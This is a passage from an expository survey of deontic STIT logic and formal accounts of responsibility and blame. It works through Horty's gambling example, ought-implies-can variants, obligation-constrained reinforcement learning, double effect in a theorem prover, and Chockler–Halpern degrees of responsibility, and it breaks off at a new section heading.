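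This reasoning works only if the states do not depend on the agent's action. Another student might argue, "If I'm going to pass, I'm better off having slacked, and if I'm going to fail, I'm also better off having slacked." The argument ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Horty avoids this mistake by defining states as other agents' simultaneous choices, which independence keeps separate from the agent's own.

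The same definitions apply to groups. Ruhr University Bochum's notes describe two people organising a party, each of whom can invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The party is worth 10 if both guests are invited, 2 if both hosts invite the same guest, 1 if only one host invites anybody, and 0 if neither does. Each host ought to invite A or B, but neither is obliged to invite A in particular. As a pair, they ought to invite both guests. If both hosts invite A, each has done what they individually ought to do, but the pair has not done what it ought to do.

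Van Berkel reports that Yuko Murakami proved this logic of obligation sound, complete and decidable in 2005, so a program can in principle determine whether a given formula is valid. All the principles of SDL still hold for ⊙, including inheritance, so Ross's puzzle about the letter still arises.

### Does the bet refute the reduction?

Critics have accepted that gambling isn't obligatory but disputed what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jan Broersen and Leendert van der Torre, and separately McNamara, questioned whether the argument still works if "it ought to be" has a non-standard semantics. McNamara's review explains that on Horty's account, anything necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. Gambling is necessary for winning, so if it ought to be that Ann wins, it ought to be that she gambles. This is the inheritance principle again, which many logicians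 reject because of the letter and robbery examples. Without it, one could accept that it ought to be that Ann wins, deny that it ought to be that she gambles, and keep the reduction.

That seems right. Horty refuted the reduction only in combination with one particular account of what ought to be. But a defender of the reduction still has to produce another account that gives the right result about the bet, and if they drop inheritance, they also lose inferences that most people want to keep.

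The encyclopedia also reports Sven Danielsson's objection that very similar problems arise where no agency is involved. Suppose a village in a drought will just about manage without a storm, while a storm would either fill the reservoir or burst the dam. On the best history a storm fills the reservoir, so it ought to be that there is a storm. This sounds as wrong as the verdict about Ann, although nobody is choosing anything. If Danielsson is right, the fault may lie in evaluating only the best histories, and not in the step from "ought to be" to "ought to do". A defender of Horty could answer that "there ought to be a storm" is acceptable as a wish because nobody can act on it, whereas Ann can act on "you ought to gamble". I think Danielsson's objection weakens the diagnosis more than the conclusion, since O([a]g) is not a good translation of "Ann ought to gamble" wherever the fault lies.

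Bartha raises a smaller problem with the example. Horty's theory is broadly utilitarian, and whatever Ann wins, the bookmaker loses. If Ann and the bookmaker count equally, all three histories have the same value, so none is best. Bartha fixes this by replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that could lead to cheap energy for everyone or to a nuclear disaster.

McNamara's most damaging criticism is that dominance gives people far too few obligations, because almost every ordinary duty carries some risk. Suppose he has promised to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At every junction another driver could run the lights and kill him. If that happened, driving would be far worse than staying at home, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and on this account he has no obligation to keep the appointment. The obvious remedy is to weigh outcomes by their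 probability, but Horty avoided this because he thought such probabilities were often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other people's choices. McNamara replies that people manage such situations every day without numerical probabilities, so they must be relying on something more than dominance.

### Ten ways to read "ought implies can"

Ann has no action that guarantees winning, so on Horty's account it is never true that she ought to see to it that she wins. His logic thus includes a version of the principle that ought implies can. Philosophers have understood "can" here in very different ways. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten readings of the principle and determine which imply which others.

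Their models contain no values. For each agent, some worlds are simply ideal, and Oᵢ(p), "it ought to be the case for agent i that p", is true if p is true in all of them. In the weakest system, the ideal worlds need not be within anybody's reach. Van Berkel and Lyon then consider four optional conditions:

- Consistency: there is always at least one ideal world.
- Reach: every ideal world belongs to the present moment, so it can still become actual.
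- Whole choices: if a world is ideal, so is every other world that the agent's choice in it leaves open.
- One whole choice: there is at least one ideal world for which this is true.

The table shows what each reading requires if p is obligatory for agent i, and which conditions are enough to prove it.

| Meaning of "can" | Requirement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | ¬Oᵢ(¬p) | consistency |
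| Actually possible | ◇p | consistency, reach |
| Able | ◇[i]p | reach, one whole choice |
| Able to be violated | ◇¬p | none |
| Able to refrain | ◇[i]¬[i]p | none |
| Has the opportunity | ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | consistency, reach |
| Has ability and opportunity | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | reach, one whole choice |
| In control | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p | reach, one whole choice |
| Ought to be possible | Oᵢ(◇p) | none |
| Ought to be able | Oᵢ(◇[i]p) | whole choices |

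Ann's bet shows how several of the readings differ. A duty to win passes the test of actual possibility, because she wins on h1, but fails the test of ability. A duty to end up with at least $5 passes the test of ability, since she can keep her money, and the test of opportunity, since she could gamble and lose. But it fails the test of control, because she has no action that guarantees ending up with less than $5. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest that the control reading may be too strong, and this example supports them. It would be odd to excuse Ann from looking after someone else's $5 because she can risk losing it but can't guarantee that she will.

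Two of the entries with no conditions are less informative than they look. For the five readings from "able to be violated" to "in control", van Berkel and Lyon restrict the principle to obligations that are violable by definition, so "ought implies violable" is true automatically. They concede that this may seem ad hoc. "Ought to be possible" is also true automatically, because whatever is true in an ideal world is possible there.

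Each of the sixteen combinations of the four conditions has a proof system, with a rule for each condition. The search for a proof starts from the formula and works backwards. If it succeeds, the formula holds in every model that meets those conditions, and if it fails, the failed attempt can supply a counterexample. Van Berkel and Lyon use this method to show that consistent obligations do not imply that agents ought to be able to fulfil them. Their countermodel has one agent and two ideal worlds, and p is obligatory because it is true in both. But in one of these ideal worlds, the agent's only choice also leaves open a third world where p is false, so the agent cannot guarantee p there.

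Philosophers can use the ordering of the systems to see what they commit themselves to. Anyone who accepts that ought implies ability must also accept that ought implies actual and logical possibility, but need not accept that agents ought to be able to do what they ought to do. The strongest system, with consistency, reach and whole choices, is the logic of Horty's dominance ought. Some may find this system too strong as an account of what ought to be. McNamara objects that it is already settled that some children will starve, yet this ought not to be so. That claim cannot be expressed if every ideal world must be within reach, but the systems without that condition allow it.

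### Obligations for a learning program

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy assigns an action to every state. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy an obligation.

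To interpret obligations, they unroll the decision process into a STIT tree. The initial state becomes the first moment, each state that may follow becomes a later moment, and the actions available in a state become the agent's choices at that moment. Their version of Horty's ought replaces dominance with expected value, so the optimal actions are those with the highest probability-weighted average outcome. If Ann's coin is fair, gambling and keeping the money are both worth $5 on average, and she may do either. If she has a 60% chance of winning, gambling is worth $6 and she ought to gamble. This also answers McNamara's worry about driving, at least where someone can supply the probabilities.

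A typical obligation in this setting is that a robot reaches its goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. The algorithm begins with a policy that satisfies the obligation. Then, in each state in turn, it discards the actions whose probability of success is below the threshold and switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement. It stops when a full round changes nothing.

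Makarova and Abbas prove that this procedure always ends with a policy that satisfies the obligation and is locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change of action in a single state would increase the reward. Each change preserves the obligation and increases the reward, and there are only finitely many policies, so the procedure must stop. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require changing several actions together.

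This happened in their experiments, which used two very small models. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both obligations they tried. In a grid world with six states, it got stuck. On one task it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Adding occasional random choices helped, but for the obligation to avoid the hazard, even with the best setting the algorithm reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

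STIT logic makes a modest contribution here. Makarova and Abbas say that their theorem and its proof do not use the parts of the formalism specific to STIT. The translation serves to justify calling the constraint an obligation. In Horty's theory obligations come from values, so a constraint must correspond to a second set of rewards that the program would maximise by obeying it. The designers state the constraint, but nobody writes down these rewards. Makarova and Abbas note that this is close to circular, because someone who needs a formula to decide which histories are best cannot then explain the formula by appeal to the best histories.

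### Duties and powers

Lawyers need to describe both what people ought to do and how people change what others ought to do. In 1917 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished eight basic legal relations. Four of them, including duty, claim and privilege, concern what someone must or may do. The other four concern the power to change such relations, or the lack of it. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) expresses these ideas in STIT logic by adding operators for "at the next moment" (X) and "until".

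Suppose Ben has a duty to Ann to apologise publicly. If b is Ben and p is "Ben apologises", the duty is written O_b[b]p, "Ben ought to see to it that he apologises". Ann's claim against Ben has the same formula, because in Hohfeld's theory a claim and the corresponding duty are the same relation, described from the position of one party or the other. A privilege is the absence of a contrary duty. Ann has the privilege of publishing her own article if she has no duty to see to it that it remains unpublished. This is written ¬O_a[a]¬q, where a is Ann and q is "Ann's article appears".

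A power is the ability to bring about a new legal situation, written ◇[a]X(r), where r describes who will then owe what. If Ben offers to sell Ann his phone, she has the power to make it the case that, at the next moment, she ought to pay him and he ought to hand over the phone. The formula needs the ◇ because Ann can have this power without using it. It also needs the X because in this logic the obligations at a given moment are settled whatever anyone does at that moment, so Ann's acceptance can only affect what she and Ben owe each other afterwards.

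Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete and that the logic is decidable, although their upper bound on the memory a program might need is enormous. They also acknowledge two limitations. The symbol ◇ stands for physical possibility, not legal power, so the formula wrongly implies that an owner locked in a room without a phone or a pen has lost her legal power to sell her house. The obligation operator specifies only the person who has the duty, so the formula is the same whether Ben owes an apology only to Ann or only to Carla. Rong and Ding considered adding a second index for the person to whom the duty is owed, but left open how such duties combine into what Ben ought to do overall.

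Their models also mark some actions as allowed without any account of why, and include no principle that makes a duty persist until someone fulfils or cancels it.

### Choosing without deliberating

Deliberative STIT requires only that the agent's action guarantees p and that p could have been false, so despite its name, an agent can satisfy it without deliberating. Someone who decides by rolling a die meets this condition, and so does a program that looks up its next action in a table. McNamara adds that the condition may exclude real deliberation. In an example from John Locke, a man who doesn't know that the door of his room is locked weighs up staying and leaving, and chooses to stay. Because it is already settled that he will stay, he does not see to it that he stays in the sense of deliberative STIT.

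The basic models also leave out why people act. McNamara writes, "No intentions are represented." Van Berkel describes norms as giving agents reasons to act, and notes that agents may not understand why a norm applies to them, or may disagree with the reasons they hear. In a STIT model, an obligation is a fact about which actions are optimal or ideal, and the agent need not know this fact or be able to explain it.

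Ann might keep her $5 because she has promised her sister to stop gambling, or only because she misheard the offer. The tree, her choices and the values of the histories can be the same in both cases, and then exactly the same STIT formulas are true. To tell the cases apart, logicians have to add operators for what Ann knows and intends.

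## Responsibility of one agent: what was done, known and intended

A nurse injects a patient with the contents of a vial labelled as an ordinary painkiller. The vial actually contains a stronger drug, which relieves the pain but damages this patient's kidneys. How much the nurse is to blame depends on what she knew and what she was trying to do, and a plain STIT model represents neither.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) adds knowledge and intention to STIT logic in order to define the kinds of responsibility that a court has to tell apart, for example when it decides whether a driver who killed a traffic officer committed murder. The theory covers only responsibility for what has already happened, not duties still to be carried out.

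Let n be the nurse and let h stand for "the drug damages the patient's kidneys". Besides □ and ◇, the language has five operators:

- [n]h: the nurse sees to it that h.
- K(h): she knows that h.
- I(h): she intends that h.
- ⊙[n]h: she objectively ought to see to it that h.
- ⊙ˢ[n]h: she subjectively ought to see to it that h.

A situation is a moment together with a history. K(h) is true if h holds in every situation the nurse cannot tell apart from the actual one. She can know only what her own action guarantees, so she cannot know what a colleague is choosing at the same instant. An intention is a set of situations she considers possible before she acts, and I(h) is true if h holds in every situation in at least one of her intentions. Any two of her intentions must overlap, which keeps them consistent.

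Ramírez Abarca lists belief among the components of responsibility, but this language has no operator for it. An earlier version, in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2022), included one.

### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

The theory has three categories of responsibility, which Jan Broersen derived from the legal concept of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind". An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if she brought it about, informationally responsible if she did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if she did so knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions:

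| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [n]h ∧ ◇[n]¬h | h ∧ ◇[n]¬h |
| Informational | K[n]h ∧ ◇K[n]¬h | h ∧ K¬[n]¬h ∧ ◇K[n]¬h |
| Motivational | K[n]h ∧ I[n]h ∧ ◇K[n]¬h | h ∧ K¬[n]¬h ∧ I¬[n]¬h ∧ ◇K[n]¬h |

Every formula ends with the condition that the nurse could have prevented the damage, which the next section examines. In the lower two rows, she must have been able to prevent it *knowingly*. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this makes the theory lenient on blameworthy agents. For example, a nurse who deliberately poisons a patient is not motivationally responsible if she knew of no way to save him.

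Suppose the nurse cannot tell whether the label is right. For her there are two possible moments, one with a correct vial and one with a wrong vial, and at each she can inject or withhold. The vial is in fact wrong, and she injects. She is causally responsible, because injecting guarantees the damage and withholding would have prevented it. But she does not know that she is causing damage, because the same injection would cause none if the vial were correct. K[n]h is false, so she is not informationally responsible. If she knows that the label is wrong, only the moment with the wrong vial remains, and K[n]h is true.

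The active form requires guaranteeing an outcome, rather than just failing to rule it out as in the passive form. The active form therefore always implies the passive form, but the reverse fails when the agent's action leaves the outcome open. If the drug damages only some patients' kidneys, injecting it does not guarantee damage, so a nurse who gives it to a patient it harms is responsible only in the passive sense. "Omission" is an odd word for this, since she gave the injection. A nurse who leaves the wrong drip running, knowing that it will certainly do damage, counts as actively responsible even though she only let it continue.

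### What she ought to have done

The theory adds obligation to get from responsibility to blame. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought, which does not depend on what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses three puzzles from Horty to show why a second, subjective ought is necessary.

In Horty's puzzles, the coin is already on the table, hidden under somebody's hand. Ann may bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing.

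- If declining pays 5, the best action is a bet on heads when the coin shows heads and a bet on tails when it shows tails. Either way it is a bet, so Ann knows that she objectively ought to gamble.
- If declining pays 10, declining seems the only sensible choice. But a correct bet would be just as good, so she has no objective obligation to decline.
- If declining pays nothing, she knows that she objectively ought to win, but has no way of knowingly doing so.

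The subjective ought compares actions across all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. One action is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in each of these moments. The formula ⊙ˢ[n]p is true if every undominated action guarantees p in all of these moments. On this definition, Ann has no obligation to gamble in the first puzzle, ought to decline in the second, and has no obligation to win in the third.

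In the nurse example, an injection from a correct vial has value 1, withholding has value 0, and an injection that damages the kidneys has value −1. When the vial is wrong, the nurse objectively ought to avoid the damage by withholding. If she cannot tell that the vial is wrong, she has no subjective obligation to do so, because injecting is better at one of the two moments she cannot tell apart and worse at the other. If she knows the vial is wrong, she has both obligations.

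An agent who does what she ought to do earns praise, and an agent who refrains earns blame. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes four levels. The highest applies when the agent has both obligations, followed by the subjective one alone, the objective one alone, and neither. Within a level, the degree is low if the responsibility is merely causal, middle if it is also informational and high if it is motivational as well. The verdicts on the nurse, after an injection that has damaged the patient's kidneys, are:

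| What she knows and wants | Causal | Informational | Motivational | Obligation to avoid damage | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell that the label is wrong, wants to relieve pain | active | no | no | objective only | low |
| Knows, wants only to finish her round | active | active | no | both | middle |
| Knows, wants to damage the kidneys | active | active | active | both | high |
| Knows, wants to relieve pain | active | active | active | both | high |
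| Knows that the drug damages only some patients, wants only to finish her round | passive | passive | no | neither | none |

(She can finish her round whether she injects or withholds.)

The first three rows agree with what most people would think. In the fourth, a nurse who wanted to help gets the same verdict as one who wanted to do harm, for reasons explained in the section on side effects. In the last row, a nurse who knowingly gambled with a patient's health is acquitted because she violated no obligation. The injection could have turned out better than withholding it, so withholding does not dominate injecting. McNamara's complaint that dominance yields too few obligations applies here too.

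The first row also covers both a nurse who checked the label twice and one who strongly suspected a mix-up. Neither *knows* that the label is wrong, so both get the same verdict. To distinguish them, the logic would have to represent how likely each thought an error was.

The logic's proof system is sound, but Ramírez Abarca leaves open whether it is complete and whether the logic is decidable. The completeness proof covers only a variant of the logic in which the two oughts may use different values for the same history.

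### Ten miners in one of two shafts

A well-known puzzle shows why likelihood matters. Cignarale takes it from a 2010 paper by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the right one, everybody lives. If they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water spreads over both shafts and one miner drowns.

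Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

The argument works for the objective ought, because the best action is to block whichever shaft the miners are in. The subjective ought supports neither the argument nor the popular answer. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners, which is worse than blocking A if the miners are in A and better if they are in B. None of the actions dominates another, so the rescuers may choose any of them.

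Expected value does give the popular answer. If both shafts are equally likely, the expected numbers of survivors are:

- block A: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- block B: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- block neither: ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9

Blocking A becomes the better choice only when the probability that the miners are there exceeds 90%.

Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic derives the same result formally. The model has six worlds, one for each combination of the shaft the miners are in (A or B) and the number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). A world's value is its number of survivors. Each action has a condition that selects the worlds it can lead to. For blocking A, these are the world where the miners are in A and ten survive and the world where they are in B and none survive. The logic averages the values of the selected worlds, treating them as equally likely, which gives 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B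 and 9 for blocking neither. Blocking neither has the highest average, so "the rescuers ought to block neither" is true, and the corresponding statements for blocking A and blocking B are false.

Obligations in this logic have the form O(action | condition), but the condition only has to be true after the action and does not affect the comparison of averages. "The rescuers ought to block A, given that the miners are in A" is therefore false in this model, although most people accept it. Blocking A becomes obligatory only if the model includes an event through which the rescuers find out where the miners are.

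Cignarale's other example includes such an event. Alice is about to treat a patient. One drug nearly always works but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy, and another works 40% of the time with or without the allergy. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic, so the first drug has an average of 50 for her and she ought to choose it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the averages become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to choose the second drug. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

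This version of the logic allows only equal probabilities, so it still cannot distinguish the careful nurse from the suspicious one. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) let each agent assign her own probabilities and define a "doxastic" ought, which requires whatever results from every action with the highest expected value. In their example, from the film *The Verdict*, an anaesthetist relies on a chart that wrongly implies that the patient has an empty stomach, and the anaesthetic kills him. Objectively, she ought to have withheld it, while the subjective ought requires neither giving nor withholding it. The doxastic ought required her to give it, and she knew this. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen count that as a good reason to excuse her.

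The nurse's case works the same way. If she is 90% sure of the label, injecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding, so she ought to inject. If she is only 40% sure, the value of injecting is −0.2 and she ought to withhold. Under this definition, her excuse depends on how confident she was, whether or not that confidence was justified.

### Intending the side effects

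The nurse in the fourth row of the table wants to relieve pain and knows that the drug will also damage the patient's kidneys. Most people would say that she foresees the damage without intending it. In Ramírez Abarca's logic she intends it. Let r stand for "the drug relieves the pain":

1. □K([n]r → [n]h). Whatever she does, she knows that relieving the pain means damaging the kidneys.
2. I([n]r → [n]h). From line 1, by an axiom that agents intend whatever they know to be settled.
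3. I[n]r → I[n]h. From line 2, by the counterpart for intention of SDL's principle K.
4. I[n]r. Premise.
5. I[n]h. From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.

The axiom behind line 2 is strange even on its own, because it implies that if the nurse knows that it is Tuesday, and nothing she does can change that, she intends it to be Tuesday.

Philosophers call this the side-effect problem. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes it through principles that a logic of intention should not contain. One is closure under entailment, which says that anyone who intends p also intends everything that follows logically from p. A weaker one is closure under equivalence, which says that anyone who intends p also intends q if p and q each follow from the other. The paper argues that even the weaker principle fails, because people can intend only what they control. For example, "the nurse gives the injection"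 is logically equivalent to "the nurse gives the injection, and either it rains or it doesn't", but the weather is not part of her plan.

Giving up closure under equivalence is a radical step. Equivalent sentences hold in exactly the same situations, so if intentions are sets of situations, anyone who intends one sentence must intend the other. A logic without this principle must distinguish sentences by more than the situations in which they hold.

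### Double effect in a theorem prover

The difference between intending harm and foreseeing it is central to the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised it and checked two cases with a theorem prover. An action passes if it meets four conditions:

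- The action is not forbidden.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also stated a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would otherwise have happened.

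Their system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, combines a theory of events in time with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Rules of inference, rather than possible worlds, give the operators their meaning. An agent has an intention only if some rule produces it. In the simulations, the agent intends to save two people because it knows its situation and correctly believes that it ought to save them in that situation. No rule turns a foreseen side effect into an intention, so the system avoids the derivation above. However, "the agent intends no bad effect" now means that there is no proof that the agent intends one. Because first-order logic is undecidable, no program can confirm this in every case.

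The program decides whether a bad effect is a means to a good one by deleting every statement about the things involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect still comes about. The test cases were two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. Without the third person, switching still saves the two, so his death is a side effect and switching passes. Pushing no longer saves anyone, so his death is a means and pushing fails. These verdicts match the pattern that Marc Hauser and colleagues found in 2007 when they put such dilemmas to a large number of people.

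Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test loses its intuitive sense when the two effects involve the same objects, as they do in the nurse example. If we delete every statement about the patient, the pain relief disappears along with the kidney damage, so the test classifies the damage as a means to the relief. This limitation is serious because painkillers with harmful side effects are among the standard applications of the doctrine.

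The doctrine also requires access to an agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, but an observer could not tell which one that is from their behaviour, which is identical here. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, mention uses of the same calculus for further versions of double effect, for *akrasia* (giving in to temptation against one's principles) and for virtue ethics. They were still sketching an algorithm to automate proofs in the calculus at the time.

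### Responsibility as a score

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, leave out intention and measure responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that raising the probability of a bad outcome is a ground for responsibility in its own right, separate from causing the outcome. In one of their examples, an autonomous vehicle approaches a deer. Suppose swerving avoids a crash 40% of the time, while driving on leads to a crash only if the deer stays where it is, and nobody knows how likely that is. They compare three scores:

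- *Likelihood* is the increase in the probability of a crash even if everything outside the vehicle's control goes well. Swerving scores 0.6, and driving on scores 0 because the deer might move.
- *Risk* is the largest avoidable increase under any assumption about the deer. Swerving scores 0.6. Driving on scores 0.4, because if the deer stays, a crash is certain instead of 60% likely.
- *Negligence* is the risk minus that of the least risky option. Swerving scores 0.2 and driving on scores 0.

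The nurse may be unable to rule out a wrong label and have no probability for it. Injecting then scores 1 for risk, because if the label is wrong, the injection guarantees damage that withholding would have prevented. It also scores 1 for negligence, because withholding carries no risk of damage. Under Ramírez Abarca's theory, she bears only a low degree of blame. The risk and negligence scores depend heavily on how the modeller represents the nurse's ignorance, since both drop to 0.01 if the modeller instead gives the injection itself a 1% chance of causing damage.

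The scores can also cover a series of decisions, a case Ramírez Abarca leaves for future work. If an operator ignores a machine's warning twice, with a score of 0.9 each time, the rule that Hiller and colleagues favour gives a total of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

Instead of defending one score, Hiller and colleagues state general requirements and ask which of them a score can satisfy together. Three of them seem hard to reject:

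- An action gets the same score in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- An agent who takes the only action that leads to a good outcome scores 0.
- An agent who takes the only action that leads to a bad outcome scores 1.

No score can satisfy all three requirements. Hiller and colleagues prove this with two vehicles that must both swerve left or both swerve right, but an example with one agent also shows it. Suppose a nurse must inject one of two identical vials, one containing medicine and the other poison, and she takes the left one. She must score 0 if it holds the medicine and 1 if it holds the poison. But she cannot tell these situations apart, so her score must be the same in both. Hiller and colleagues would rather weaken the other two requirements than let responsibility depend on facts the agent does not know. They also show that any score that meets the first requirement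 must either leave a responsibility gap in some cases or hold some agents responsible whatever they do.

Ramírez Abarca's categories avoid the contradiction because no one category has to meet all three requirements. Causal responsibility depends on which vial the nurse happened to pick, so it violates the first. Informational responsibility is the same in both situations, but it violates the third, because a nurse who unknowingly picks the poison has no informational responsibility. Anyone who needs a single verdict, such as a court that must convict or acquit, still has to decide which of these two kinds of responsibility should count.

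## Responsibility for shared outcomes: votes and polluting factories

Every kind of responsibility in Ramírez Abarca's theory requires that the nurse could have prevented the damage. But when several agents contribute to an outcome, often none of them could have prevented it alone. If a committee votes unanimously for a disastrous project, no member could have changed the result by voting differently. Some formal definitions therefore imply that nobody was responsible, which is a strange conclusion.

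### Causes that make no difference

A causal model consists of variables and equations that link them. Suppose two factories stand on a river, and 15 kg of a pollutant would kill the fish. Each factory has 10 kg of it. Let A be 1 if factory A dumps its pollutant and 0 if it does not, define B likewise for factory B, and let F be 1 if the fish die and 0 if they do not. The fish die only if both factories dump, so the equation is F = A ∧ B. Factors outside the model, such as the price of waste disposal, determine A and B.

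To find what would have happened if factory A had held back, we set A to 0, leave everything else alone and recompute. If both factories actually dumped, F changes from 1 to 0. The death of the fish therefore counterfactually depends on what factory A did and, by the same reasoning, on what factory B did.

Now suppose each factory has 20 kg, so that either alone could kill the fish. The equation becomes F = A ∨ B. If both dump, the fish still die when we set A to 0, because factory B's pollutant is still in the river. The same is true of setting B to 0. If causes had to pass this simple test, neither factory would have caused the death of the fish.

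The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl relaxed the test. In their account, an act can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning with certain other variables held fixed. If we fix factory B as not dumping, the death of the fish depends on factory A, so factory A's dumping is a cause. Further conditions exclude misleading contingencies and keep irrelevant acts, such as factory A repainting its gate, from counting as part of the cause.

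Which events count as causes depends on the variables the modeller includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause, which is what most people would say.

### How much one vote matters

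Causation in this sense is all or nothing, but a voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close race. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) therefore defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 if the act is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive.

Suppose eleven people vote and the majority wins:

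- If the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch sides before one voter becomes decisive, because the result is then 6–5. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.
- If the vote is 6–5, every voter on the winning side is already decisive. So k = 0, and each of the six has a degree of 1. The five losing voters did not cause the result and have a degree of 0.

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one. Each factory has a degree of 1 in the first river example, where both had to dump to kill the fish, and a degree of 1/2 in the second, where either was enough, if both dump.

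There is some evidence that people judge in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science for AI researchers, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either simple counterfactual dependence or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

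Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to test fault tolerance in engineering, since a component with a degree of responsibility of 1 for some outcome has no backup.

### Blame, alternatives and cost

The degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define blame by what the agent believed before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by the probability of each.

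Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks. Nobody knows which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

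The definition of blame can be applied to any set of beliefs. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for them relative to his actual beliefs. A lawyer may argue that the doctor should have read the literature, and his blame is high relative to the beliefs he would have had if he had read it.

Chockler and Halpern did not intend this as a theory of moral responsibility, because it leaves out intentions and the alternatives that were open to the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation, intention and blameworthiness as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Their degree of blameworthiness compares what the agent did, a, with each alternative, a′:

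blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under a than under a′, or 0 if it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more a′ would have cost the agent than a, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest of these values across all the alternatives.

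Suppose Bob lets Tom die when he could have saved him by giving up his own life. The difference in probability is 1, the largest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If his death counts as a cost of 100 and N is 125, his blameworthiness is 1 × (125 − 100)/125 = 0.2. If he could instead have thrown Tom a rope at a cost of 5, his blameworthiness would be 0.96. These values depend heavily on N. With N = 1,000, Bob's blameworthiness for not sacrificing himself rises to 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight of cost is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation.

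Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it does nothing for five of them but reduces the sixth person's risk of death to 20%. If pulling the lever has no drawbacks, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

### A hundred fishermen

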